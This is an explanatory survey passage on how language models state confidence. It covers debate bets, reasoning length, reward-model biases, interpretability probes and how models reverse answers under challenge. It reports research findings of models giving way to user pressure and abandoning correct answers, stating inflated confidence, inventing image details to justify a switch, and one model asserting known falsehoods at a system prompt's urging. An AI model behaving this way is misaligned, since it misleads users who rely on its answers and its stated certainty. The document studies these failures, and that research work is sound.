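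Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible for both sides of a debate to have at least a 75% chance of winning. Calibrated debaters could still both bet 75% or more sometimes, but one of the two bets would lose each time. For bets that high to win 75% of the time overall, there would have to be at least twice as many debates in which only one side bet that much, even if that side always won. Calibrated debaters could therefore both bet 75% or more in at most a third of debates, whereas the models did so in 61.7%.

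People can also be overconfident before a debate. Prasad and Nguyen compare the models' opening bets with an earlier study of college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average. All ten models made opening bets above 65% when they faced a different model. The students' estimates varied far more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models in the first condition.

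Telling the models that their chance was exactly 50% removed the excess from their opening bets, on average. All twelve of o3-mini's opening bets were exactly 50%. The average then rose by 7 points, but about half of that rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which had opened at 36% and 43%, so part of it corrected bets that had been too low. The second step, from 55.8% to 57.1%, was small enough to be chance. Some inflation remained despite the direct reminder of the odds, but much less than in the other three conditions.

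### Is a bet a belief?

The models may have bet high because they were acting as advocates, without having estimated their chances of winning. Their instructions assigned them a side and asked for a persuasive case, and they placed each bet right after a speech for that side and before the opponent replied. A high bet is a likely continuation of such a text, even if the model would report lower confidence in another setting.

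The word "bet" is also ambiguous. Prasad and Nguyen wanted a probability, but they told the models to think of their bets as dollar amounts to encourage moderation. Someone who stakes b dollars at even odds, with probability p of winning, gains b(2p − 1) on average. For any p above 50%, this grows with b, so a bettor who cares only about the average should stake the full 100 dollars even on a 51% chance. A bet of 83 therefore doesn't necessarily mean an estimate of 83%.

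These objections explain the high level of the bets better than they explain the rise. The wording was the same in each round, and every bet followed a speech by the model itself. The transcript also became more balanced. At the first bet, the model had seen only its own speeches, but by the third it had seen three of its own and two of its opponent's. If the one-sided transcript were the only cause, confidence should have fallen.

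Bluffing is also an unlikely explanation, because models whose opponents could see their bets behaved almost exactly like models that bet in private. Most bets agreed with the private reasoning written beside them. Where that reasoning included a numerical estimate, 9.4% of bets disagreed with it in debates between different models, the lowest rate of the four conditions.

None of this rules out role-play, since a model can play an advocate in its private notes too. A better test would give the same transcript to a copy of the model that had argued neither side. If that copy put the chance near 50%, the inflation would come from the role, and developers could avoid it by asking a copy without a side. Someone who reads the debater's own figure would be misled whether or not role-play is the cause. The experiment is good evidence that models report rising confidence while they argue a case,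 but weaker evidence about ordinary factual questions, where nobody has told the model which answer to defend. Studies with neutral follow-ups, covered in a later section, are more direct evidence about those questions.

### Longer reasoning and the lock-in account

Longer reasoning can make a model more confident in wrong answers, even when it has no opponent or assigned side. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how much text o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced before answering, then looked at the questions that the models got wrong at low, medium and high effort alike. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. Between low and high effort, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

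This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the selection leaves out every question that extra reasoning helped a model get right. Suppose more effort raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, and the model raises its confidence on every question from 60% to 70%. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but its confidence in the answers that are still wrong has risen by ten points. This pattern will always appear when a model's confidence doesn't distinguish the answers that the extra work failed to fix.

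Results on complete question sets are a fairer test, and they were mixed. Averaged over all the sets, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and the ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short, obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly while the ECE rose much more. Thinking for longer adds little on these questions, as with the Tay Bridge question, and the inflation view predicts worse calibration in such cases. However, the results cover only two models from early 2025.

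Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer an explanation called hypothesis lock-in. In their idealised model, a language model first settles on a candidate answer, often within its first few tokens. Each later token of its reasoning depends on the candidate and on everything written since. Text that supports the candidate is more probable than text that contradicts it, so support accumulates. The language model then generates a confidence figure based on how consistent the reasoning looks.

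Under these assumptions the answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same while confidence rises. If 30% of the first candidates are wrong and longer reasoning raises average confidence from 80% to 95%, overconfidence goes from 10 points to 25. This account would also fit the debates, where each speech adds text in favour of one side. But the conclusion depends on the assumption that reasoning cannot overturn the first candidate, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes change their answers midway.

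Their own test gives the account little support. They put 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with four limits on the length of its reasoning. The ECE was 0.104 with light reasoning, 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy, so calibration improved over the range where the theory predicts it should get worse. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every limit. By their definitions, the ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so either some of the figures are wrong or the two sets come from different answers. Only 574 of their 1,368 requests, some of which went to a larger model, produced a response they could score. Lock-in is plausible, but it still needs a proper test, such as inserting supporting text the model did not write and measuring the change in confidence.

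People show a similar effect. In 1996, John Shaw and Kimberley McClure reported that eyewitnesses became more confident in their answers after repeated questioning, but no more accurate. Mei and colleagues cite a later experiment by Shynkaruk and Thompson, in which people who had more time to think gave higher confidence ratings even when their answers stayed the same. These findings show that confidence can rise without new evidence, but they are weak evidence about the cause in a language model. A witness's memory may change between interviews, whereas a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation and only the text it processes grows.

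### Wrong suggestions and requests for reassurance

Text from someone else can also have an effect. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 factual questions that it could not answer from memory, such as the date of an event. In some sessions the prompt began with a wrong answer, presented as another AI agent's conclusion. These answers were near misses, such as the publication date instead of the event date. The model could search the web, but in the restricted condition it could not open the pages it found.

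Without a suggestion, the model's average confidence in that condition was 45.5 out of 100, and it got 32.5% of the questions right. With the wrong suggestion first, its confidence was 23.6 points higher, at 69.2, and its accuracy was 34.0%. It adopted the wrong answer in 54.2% of cases. When it could also open pages and run code, it adopted the wrong answer in only 4.2% of cases and its confidence was nearly the same as without a suggestion, so the inflation appeared only where the model had few ways to check.

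A suggestion is some evidence, however, and the model could not know that every suggestion in this condition was wrong. Liu also ran sessions that began with the correct answer, in which the model was right 99.5% of the time with an average confidence of 77.2%. If half of all suggestions were right, confidence would average 73% and accuracy 67%. This gap of about 6 points is smaller than the 13 points without any suggestion. Poor discrimination is the more serious failure, since confidence was only 8 points higher after correct suggestions than after wrong ones, although accuracy was three times as high.

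Liu also ran each trial as a separate session, so the study compared groups of sessions and did not observe confidence rising within one conversation. The registered plan classed all confidence results as exploratory. The model exceeded the plan's limit on tool calls in 15.5% of trials, which makes the whole round inconclusive under the plan's rules. A difference of 23.6 points over 53 questions is too large to ignore, but it comes from one model and needs repeating.

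Asking a model to be reassuring may raise the probability it gives, even when the prompt doesn't suggest an answer. In a small informal test, an experimenter asked GPT-4o for the probability that researchers would solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, before 2040. The prompt described the audience as a researcher or a policy-maker, and half the versions added that the model was trying to reassure that person. The experimenter ran each version eight times in fresh conversations. For both audiences, the probability was nearly 30% higher when the prompt mentioned reassurance.

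This shows that a probability can depend on the effect the model is supposed to have on its audience. But the model was following an instruction to reassure, which is different from resisting or yielding to an anxious user. We also can't tell which of the probabilities was closer to the truth. When the experimenter repeated the question within a conversation, the probabilities rose in the versions without reassurance and fell in the versions with it. A general tendency for certainty to rise would not explain the fall.

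### What preference training rewards

The inflation view also holds that training raises the level of confidence models start with. *The Polite Liar* (2025) presents the usual argument that people who compare answers tend to mark down those that admit uncertainty, reward models learn this preference, and reinforcement learning then produces models that assert things by default. The article does not test this argument, but other researchers have tested most of its steps.

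*Relying on the Unreliable* examines several collections of preference data. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in the chosen answers, at 2.72% against 2.95%. Raters therefore preferred plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty. The differences are small, and the one for hedges may have other causes, since hedged answers may also be worse answers.

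The bias was much clearer in a reward model trained on these collections. It gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to expressions of certainty and −1.86 to hedges. The article also reports that GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more hedges than expressions of certainty before preference training, while the preference-trained versions did the reverse. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers may have since changed their data in response to such findings.

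Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test of the second link. They made two copies of each answer and attached a random confidence score to each copy, between 7 and 10 for one and between 0 and 3 for the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the benchmark classed the answer as the worse of two. Only the score differed between the copies, so it must have caused the preference. When they gave the better answer a low score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

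Leng and colleagues tested the last link by training Llama 3 8B in several ways. In one version, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, and an ordinary reward model scored the responses. Another version used the same prompts with a reward model retrained to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

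| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% |
| Ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% |
| With confidence prompts and the ordinary reward model | 77.5% | 0.222 | nearly 100% |
| With confidence prompts and the retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that reward models can inflate stated confidence. The training prompts were the same and accuracy was almost equal, yet confidence differed by about eleven points. ECE was also lower with the retrained reward model on all five other question sets when the language model answered directly.

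The first two rows are less favourable to the theory. Ordinary preference training hardly changed the implied confidence, and the ECE fell because the model got more questions right. For this model, the ECE was lower after ordinary preference training in nine of Leng and colleagues' twelve comparisons, although they write that such training made calibration worse. For Mistral 7B, the other model they trained, the ECE on direct answers rose slightly on five of six question sets. The effect was probably small because the ordinary training prompts did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had few such scores to reward. If so, the harm to a commercial model's stated confidence depends on how often its training data contain such statements, and developers seldom publish those data.

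The first row also shows that the model was already about 20 points overconfident before any preference training. This doesn't fit well with a common theoretical argument that pretraining tends towards calibration and reward training towards overconfidence. The pretraining objective is a proper scoring rule for tokens, because a model does best by giving each possible next token its true probability. Mei and colleagues point out that a reward is not a proper scoring rule. If a reward model scores "confidence: 9" above "confidence: 6" after every answer, the best policy is to write 9 every time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites an analysis by Xie and colleagues that draws the same contrast between likelihood training and reward training.

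The argument works well for token probabilities, but less well for confidence that a model states in words. People who write that they are 90% sure are describing their own confidence, and a model that imitates them accurately will state the same confidence even if it is right less often than they are. The experiment with the two reward models shows that preference training can make this worse, but a model can be overconfident without it.

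It is also unclear whether preference training contributes to the rise in confidence during a conversation. A model that always reported 95% confidence would be badly overconfident, but its confidence would never rise. Researchers could test this by running the debates with versions of one model from before and after preference training. If the bets rose equally in both, the accumulating text would be the more likely cause, and changing the reward model would lower the opening bets without stopping the rise.

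## The case that pressed models give way rather than overclaim

The debating models could lower their bets but not change sides. A chatbot that has told a user the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879 can change its answer, and in many experiments models do so readily, even when the first answer was right. Researchers who stress this result see a different danger, that a careful user who asks "Are you sure?" may lead the model to abandon a correct answer and lower its justified confidence.

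Preference training may explain this too. Saadat and Nemzer cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters and reward models sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a right one. Training on such preferences rewards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. A model trained this way may treat any doubt from a user as evidence of a mistake. If so, the same training could both raise a model's stated confidence when it is unchallenged and make it abandon its answers when a user objects.

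### Doubt without evidence

The best-known early demonstration is the FlipFlop experiment. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, gave ten models seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and answering science questions. A simulated user then questioned every answer, right or wrong, with one of five fixed messages that did not suggest another answer. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

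The models changed 27% of their answers after "Are you sure?" but 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" When the user added a claim to have a PhD in linguistics to the second objection, the rate was 47%, so open disagreement mattered more than credentials.

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the changes were not random, but the difference was too small to improve accuracy. GPT-4 got 88% of the questions right at first, then changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. For every 100 questions, it lost about nine right answers and could gain at most three or four. Because it started with 7.6 times as many right answers as wrong ones, it needed to change wrong answers at least 7.6 times as often as right ones to break even, but it changed them only 2.9 times as often.

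If real users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones, GPT-4's break-even ratio falls to about 2.5, so its actual ratio of 2.9 could have produced a slight net gain. FlipFlop measures the harm from challenges made regardless of whether the answer is right, and an informed user's challenges would do less harm.

In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) asked models to think again carefully, without expressing doubt about their answers. On a test of whether arguments were valid or invalid, GPT-4 Turbo changed 98% of its wrong answers and 83% of its right ones. With only two options, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so someone who questioned only the wrong answers would conclude that the model was excellent at correcting itself. First answers were right between 62% and 70% of the time on this test and a similar one.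 At those rates, the changes would leave GPT-4 Turbo with 41% to 48% of its answers right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

When Pawitan and Holmes asked GPT-4 Turbo how confident it was in its answers on the same test, it reported 100% every time. A model can therefore overclaim and give way on the same questions, and the follow-up determines which failure a researcher sees.

The wording of the request also mattered. On questions about cause and effect, Mistral Large 2 kept 13% of its answers after the plain request to think again, but 98% when it had first reported its confidence and the request explained that the researchers always ask for a double-check. With the explanation alone, models changed their answers less than after the plain request but more than when they had also reported their confidence.

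These models are old, but some newer ones behaved in the same way in February 2026. Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and challenged each answer in two separate conversations:

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
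| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 93 right answers when the user said "You are wrong!" and only 9 when the user asked whether it was sure. But GPT-5.2 gave up 30 after the contradiction and 72 after the question, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence, since the contradiction expresses more doubt than the question. Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed under either challenge, so giving way isn't an inevitable result of how developers build these models.

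Saadat and Nemzer also asked for confidence from 1 to 100, in a third conversation. They added this number to a model's score if the answer was right, subtracted it if the answer was wrong, and averaged over all 200 questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 69.0, which they interpret as good calibration, but it could have got the same score by reporting 100 every time. GPT-5.2 scored 42.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.4, whereas always reporting 100 would have given them only 33 and 31. Their confidence must therefore have been higher, on average, on right answers than on wrong ones. Both models still abandoned many right answers under pressure, which supports the view that pressure destroys warranted confidence.

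### How models weigh opposing advice

A model that gives up a right answer may have had too little confidence in it, or it may have given the objection too much weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates these explanations. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and University College London, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The other model was invented, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. In half the conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer by replacing it with "xx" in the transcript.

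They computed confidence from the token probabilities of the two options and rescaled it to match accuracy. The results therefore concern an internal signal, and the confidence Gemma would have stated might have moved differently.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it could not see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. When the advice opposed its first answer, these rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the first answer was visible and the adviser gave no advice, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence ended up 21 points too high although it had received no new information.

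With two options and an independent adviser, a model following Bayes' rule would switch only if the adviser's accuracy was higher than its own confidence. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it switched far too easily. With an adviser that was 50% accurate, no better than chance, it switched more often than not whenever its confidence was below 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

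On average, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds should fall from 4 to about 1.7, or 63% confidence. A drop 2.58 times as large would take Gemma to about 37% and reverse its answer. Supporting advice had nearly the right effect, at 1.10 times the Bayesian change. A general tendency to agree would have exaggerated the effect of both kinds of advice, so Kumaran and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone can't explain the result.

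The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian value:

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

In an ordinary conversation a model can see its own answer, so the right-hand column is more relevant. In that column, the extra confidence from seeing the answer outweighed the overreaction to criticism, and Gemma remained slightly overconfident even after disagreement. Many of the reversals in that condition were also reasonable, since a model should defer to an adviser with 100% accuracy. The experiment is strong evidence that criticism has too much influence, but weaker evidence that models in ordinary conversations end up underconfident.

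The extra confidence disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). This counts against the simplest version of the lock-in account, in which text that supports an answer makes the model more confident in it, regardless of who wrote the text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often, and GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice, but the researchers had no access to o1-preview's token probabilities.

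### Persuasion over several rounds

Gemma received one piece of advice and no arguments, but *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* tested six models with up to four rounds of persuasion towards a false answer, using messages written by GPT-4o. After each round, the researchers asked the yes-or-no question again as a separate check and left that exchange out of the conversation. This let them record a changed answer even when the model's reply to the persuader sounded firm.

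The models varied widely in how often they gave way. With the basic messages, GPT-4o mini avoided being talked out of a right answer on 84% of the general-knowledge questions. Llama 3.2 3B did so on 4%, and most of its changes came in the first round. Larger size did not guarantee more resistance, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 held out more often than the 72-billion-parameter version. The researchers tested no leading models.

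In a second set of runs, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. In conversations where the answer eventually changed, confidence started at about 4.2 on average and fell in each round before the change, whereas bets rose in the debate experiment. However, the researchers selected these conversations because they ended in a reversal, and even confidence that varied randomly would tend to fall before one. Confidence stayed high in the conversations without a reversal, so falling confidence could still be a useful warning.

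Asking for confidence also made the answers less robust on average in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o mini lost 18.7 percentage points on average across all conditions, while Mistral 7B gained more than 36 points on the general-knowledge questions with the basic messages. The largest losses were on hate-speech judgements, where Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 61% to 5% with the basic messages and lost as much as 67 points with another persuasion strategy. However, many of those questions have no objectively correct answer.

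Pawitan and Holmes found the reverse with Mistral Large 2, whose answers became far more stable after it had reported its confidence. In their experiment, the model reported its confidence once and then got a request without any argument. In the persuasion study, the model being tested reported its confidence repeatedly while someone argued against it. Either difference could explain the conflict, and so could the choice of models. In both studies, asking for confidence changed how the model responded to pressure, so an experiment that asks at every turn may not show how a model behaves when nobody asks.

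### Reversed answers with unchanged confidence

The most recent large test, *Geometric Parrots* (September 2026), covers models from 2026 and includes both user challenges and disagreement from other models. It asked ten models about computer-generated images, for example whether a stack of blocks would tip over, then replayed each answer followed by a message from the user. Two messages suggested a different answer, one of them with a reason, and a third read "Are you sure about that? I think it might be different." The suggested answer was false if the model had been right and true if it had been wrong. A control message only asked for the final answer.

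The challenges made the models abandon more of their right answers than the control did, by amounts ranging from 6 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 73 for Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. The increase was 36 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 66 for its Claude Sonnet 5. Firmness has a drawback, however, as Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the least likely to accept a true correction. It did so at a rate 15 points above the control, compared with 28 for Grok 4.6, which was almost as firm.

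A model that gave way only when it had good reason to doubt itself would hold firm on questions it could answer by looking at the image. Grok 4.6 came close. It gave up 2% of its right answers to the simplest questions and 26% on questions about what would happen if part of the scene changed. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 70% on both kinds of question. All the models with an adjustable reasoning setting ran with reasoning at low effort or switched off, so they might do better with more time to check the image.

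This part of the experiment can't show whether a user's challenge changes confidence, because the models gave their first answers without confidence figures. Those figures come from a separate part, in which each model saw answers from three other models, or from three invented models that unanimously contradicted it. The largest change in average reported confidence was only 0.079, a rise for Claude Sonnet 5 after it saw real answers from other models. In one example, a model abandoned a right answer, reported 0.99 confidence before and after the switch, and justified its new answer by describing three holes that were not in the image.

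A steady figure can look like a sign of reliability, but when answers reverse often it is a calibration failure in itself. Suppose a calibrated model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, so ten are wrong. Someone objects, and the model reverses some answers and reports 90% confidence in the new ones. For that figure to be calibrated too, nine in ten of the new answers must be right, and each of those must replace a wrong one. There are only ten wrong answers to replace, so the model can reverse at most 11. In general,

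share of answers reversed ≤ (1 − c₁) / c₂,

where c₁ is the average confidence before the challenge and c₂ is the average confidence in the reversed answers.

GPT-5.6 Luna reported an average confidence of 0.917 before the unanimous contradiction and 0.951 after it. If its confidence was about the same for reversed answers as for the rest, these averages would justify reversing only about 9% of its answers. It abandoned 66% of its right answers and corrected 89% of its wrong ones, so at least one of the two averages must have been far too high. Counting the reversals is enough to show this, even without an answer key.

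The assumption about reversed answers matters because average confidence can hide opposite changes. Confidence may have risen when a model accepted a true correction and fallen when it adopted a false answer. Both kinds of reversal were common, since the invented models were right whenever the tested model was wrong. Separate averages would show whether the confidence figure gave users any warning of a false answer.

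### Forecasts that contradict their own reasoning

Some models also show too little confidence when nobody presses them, as they do on easy tests. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes cases from an audit in which expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the worst predictions by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2025 the agent had to predict whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. It multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by the historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%, but more than two million people voted.

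The agent also gave a United Nations ceasefire resolution an 8% chance of passing, although it had correctly described how one could pass. The Security Council adopted the resolution in that way. FutureSearch suggests that training against overconfidence might keep models from stating well-supported conclusions.

This is weak evidence for a general tendency. The auditors looked only at the worst predictions, and a calibrated forecaster who gives 8% to many events will see about one in twelve of them happen. In one of the published examples the agent was overconfident, giving an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% when it fell by only about 5%. Whether a forecast counts as underconfident also depends on how the event is worded. An 8% chance that a resolution will pass is a 92% chance that it won't, and by the usual measures that was an overconfident forecast. The cases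 do show that a model's final figure can contradict the reasoning written just above it.

### Honesty under pressure in system cards

Developers test models under some kinds of pressure before release and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes it as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed standing instructions from whoever runs a service (the system prompt) to assert things it knew to be false. It also declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

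Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Yet when users challenged Sonnet 5 about images, it abandoned right answers 66 percentage points more often than in the control. Both results can be true, because a model can improve greatly on its predecessor and still give way very often.

The best-known honesty scores do not show whether a model will keep a right answer when a user objects to it. In MASK, a test maintained by Scale Labs, one prompt gives the model a motive to state a falsehood, and other prompts establish what it states without that motive. The model fails if it contradicts its own belief. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 95.4% on MASK and 80.0% on questions that contain a false assumption. In the second test, the pressure is in the question itself,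 before the model has answered. A model could do well on both tests and still fail the FlipFlop experiment.

### Users and opponents

Models may defend their answers against opponents but defer to users, which could reconcile this evidence with their rising confidence in debates. This is plausible because preference training rewards pleasing the user, not an opponent.

None of these experiments tests the idea directly by giving a model the same objection once from a user and once from an opponent. *Geometric Parrots* comes closest, because users challenge the model in one part and other models challenge it in another. But the two parts used different kinds of question and different closing instructions, and the researchers rule out comparing them. The persuasion study varied the speaker's supposed identity, but the speaker was always a persuader. Presenting the speaker as an authority made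 Llama 3.3 70B less robust on general knowledge and Mistral 7B more robust.

Models defer to other models as well as to users. Gemma overreacted to advice from another model, and every model in the image study gave up some right answers when three models unanimously contradicted it. For the debaters, their assigned roles may matter more than who is objecting, because they could express doubt only in their bets.

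A direct test would repeat the same conversation and objection, varying only whether the objection comes from the user or a rival and whether the model has a side to defend. It would record the model's answer and confidence figure each time. If the speaker matters more, the user's objection should reverse more answers than the rival's, whether or not the model has a side. If the assigned role matters more, the model should hold firm against both whenever it has a side and give way to both when it doesn't.

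## The case that stated confidence is a behaviour of its own

GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned two thirds of its right answers when three invented models contradicted it, yet its average stated confidence hardly changed. This is puzzling if stated confidence reports how likely the model thinks its answer is to be right. A third view is that one internal process produces the stated confidence and another carries information about whether the answer is right, so the model has no single belief that its stated confidence could report well or badly. Overstating confidence and giving in to disagreement would then be separate behaviours, and training a model out of one might not change the other.

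If this view is right, researchers should find information about stated confidence and information about accuracy in different places inside a model, and should be able to change the stated confidence without changing the accuracy signal. They should also find cases where a model's actions conflict with its stated confidence.

### Reading and changing a model's internal signals

A probe reads the activations from one layer of the model, which produces several thousand of them at each token. Researchers treat these activations as the coordinates of a point h. To fit a probe, they find weights w so that the score w·h (each activation times its weight, all added up) predicts as well as possible whether the model's answers are right. The same method can be used to predict the model's stated confidence.

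The probe's weights also define a direction in this space, along which its score rises fastest. A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations in high-confidence cases and subtract the average for low-confidence cases. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. In thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always nearly orthogonal, so unrelated directions would give a value near 0.

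A probe shows that information is present, but the model may make no use of it. Researchers therefore also steer the model, which means adding a multiple of a direction v to its activations while it generates text:

h_new = h + αv.

If the stated figure rises and falls with α, the direction has a causal effect on it.

Researchers use component tracing to find the parts of a model that produce an effect. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's activations separately. Researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one detail, copy a component's output from one run into the other, and measure how much the result changes. A model has too many connections between components to test them all this way, so researchers first estimate each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how strongly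 the result responds to small changes.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes and steering on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In separate prompts, they asked each model to solve a problem and to rate its chance of solving it. They measured accuracy as the share of right answers in 50 attempts at each question. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

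Orthogonal directions can still carry related information. Suppose two activations both rise on easy questions. A probe that reads only the first is orthogonal to a probe that reads only the second, but their scores rise and fall together. To check for this, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the activations still explained 96% to 99% as much of the variation in stated confidence as before. After they removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the activations explained 72% to 96% as much of the variation in accuracy. The strongest correlation between the two sets of directions was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers, with a maximum of 0.40. The signals in this model were therefore weakly related rather than fully independent.

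The result also depends on the method for finding the directions. When Miao and Ungar subtracted averages instead of fitting probes, the similarity reached +0.26 when they asked the model only for a rating. It fell as low as −0.63 when they asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they asked for the rating first and recorded the activations before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore couldn't have caused the drop, although preparing to solve the problem might have.

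Steering along the stated-confidence direction moved Mistral 7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems anywhere from 23% to 99%. A direction found on mathematics also worked on general knowledge. However, Miao and Ungar built these directions by comparing a model's activations on the same question under eleven prompts, most of which included instructions on how cautious or confident to be. Because the question stays the same, its difficulty cancels out, so the direction would contain little information about accuracy even in a model whose stated confidence normally followed accuracy closely.

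They then combined the two tools to bring the model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. For each question, the probe estimated the model's chance of being right, and they chose the steering strength that would make the stated confidence about equal to that estimate. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B.

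This is good evidence that the models contained a better estimate than the one they stated. But that estimate came from the researchers' probe, and a developer with the probe could show its estimate to users without any steering. The probe also reads the activations before the model begins its answer, so it may measure only how hard the question is.

### Components that raise the figure

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that push its confidence up when it is wrong. They studied two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers in the transcript with the right ones and compared the two runs. They measured confidence as the average raw score the model gave to high numbers, such as 85 and 90,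 minus the average for low numbers, such as 10 and 20.

The tracing covered only cases in which inserting the right answer made confidence fall sharply. Each model has more than 500,000 connections between components, and removing the 3,000 most important connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The components that mattered were mostly in the middle and later layers. Eight of Qwen's ten most important components on one question set were also in its top ten on the other two.

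The components partly persisted when Zhao and colleagues reworded the request for a rating, which they tried with Qwen on one question set:

| Wording of the request | Original top ten components that remained | Fall in confidence measure after the substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 7.07 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | 8 | 10.63 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | 7 | 3.75 |
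| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | 6 | 3.35 |

The last wording, which is the most direct request for a probability, had the least overlap and the smallest fall. Much of the mechanism is common to all four wordings, but how strongly the stated confidence depends on the answer in the transcript varies by a factor of three.

The researchers also replaced the model's answers with others. When it had answered "architect" to a question about someone's occupation, they inserted the truth ("politician"), another phrase for it ("political leader"), a plausible mistake ("priest") or nonsense ("board game"). On average, confidence fell by about the same amount with all four types. The components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model would give. This might explain why GPT-5.6 Luna's confidence stayed high after it switched, since an answer it had adopted from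 someone else would now be the one it would give. But this is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues did not trace a model while it was changing its answer.

The study's choice of cases limits its conclusion. In other cases, inserting the right answer raised the model's stated confidence, and tracing those cases found none of the same top ten components. So the model also has components through which a right answer can raise stated confidence. The study supports a separate source of inflated confidence, but it doesn't show that stated confidence is entirely independent of correctness.

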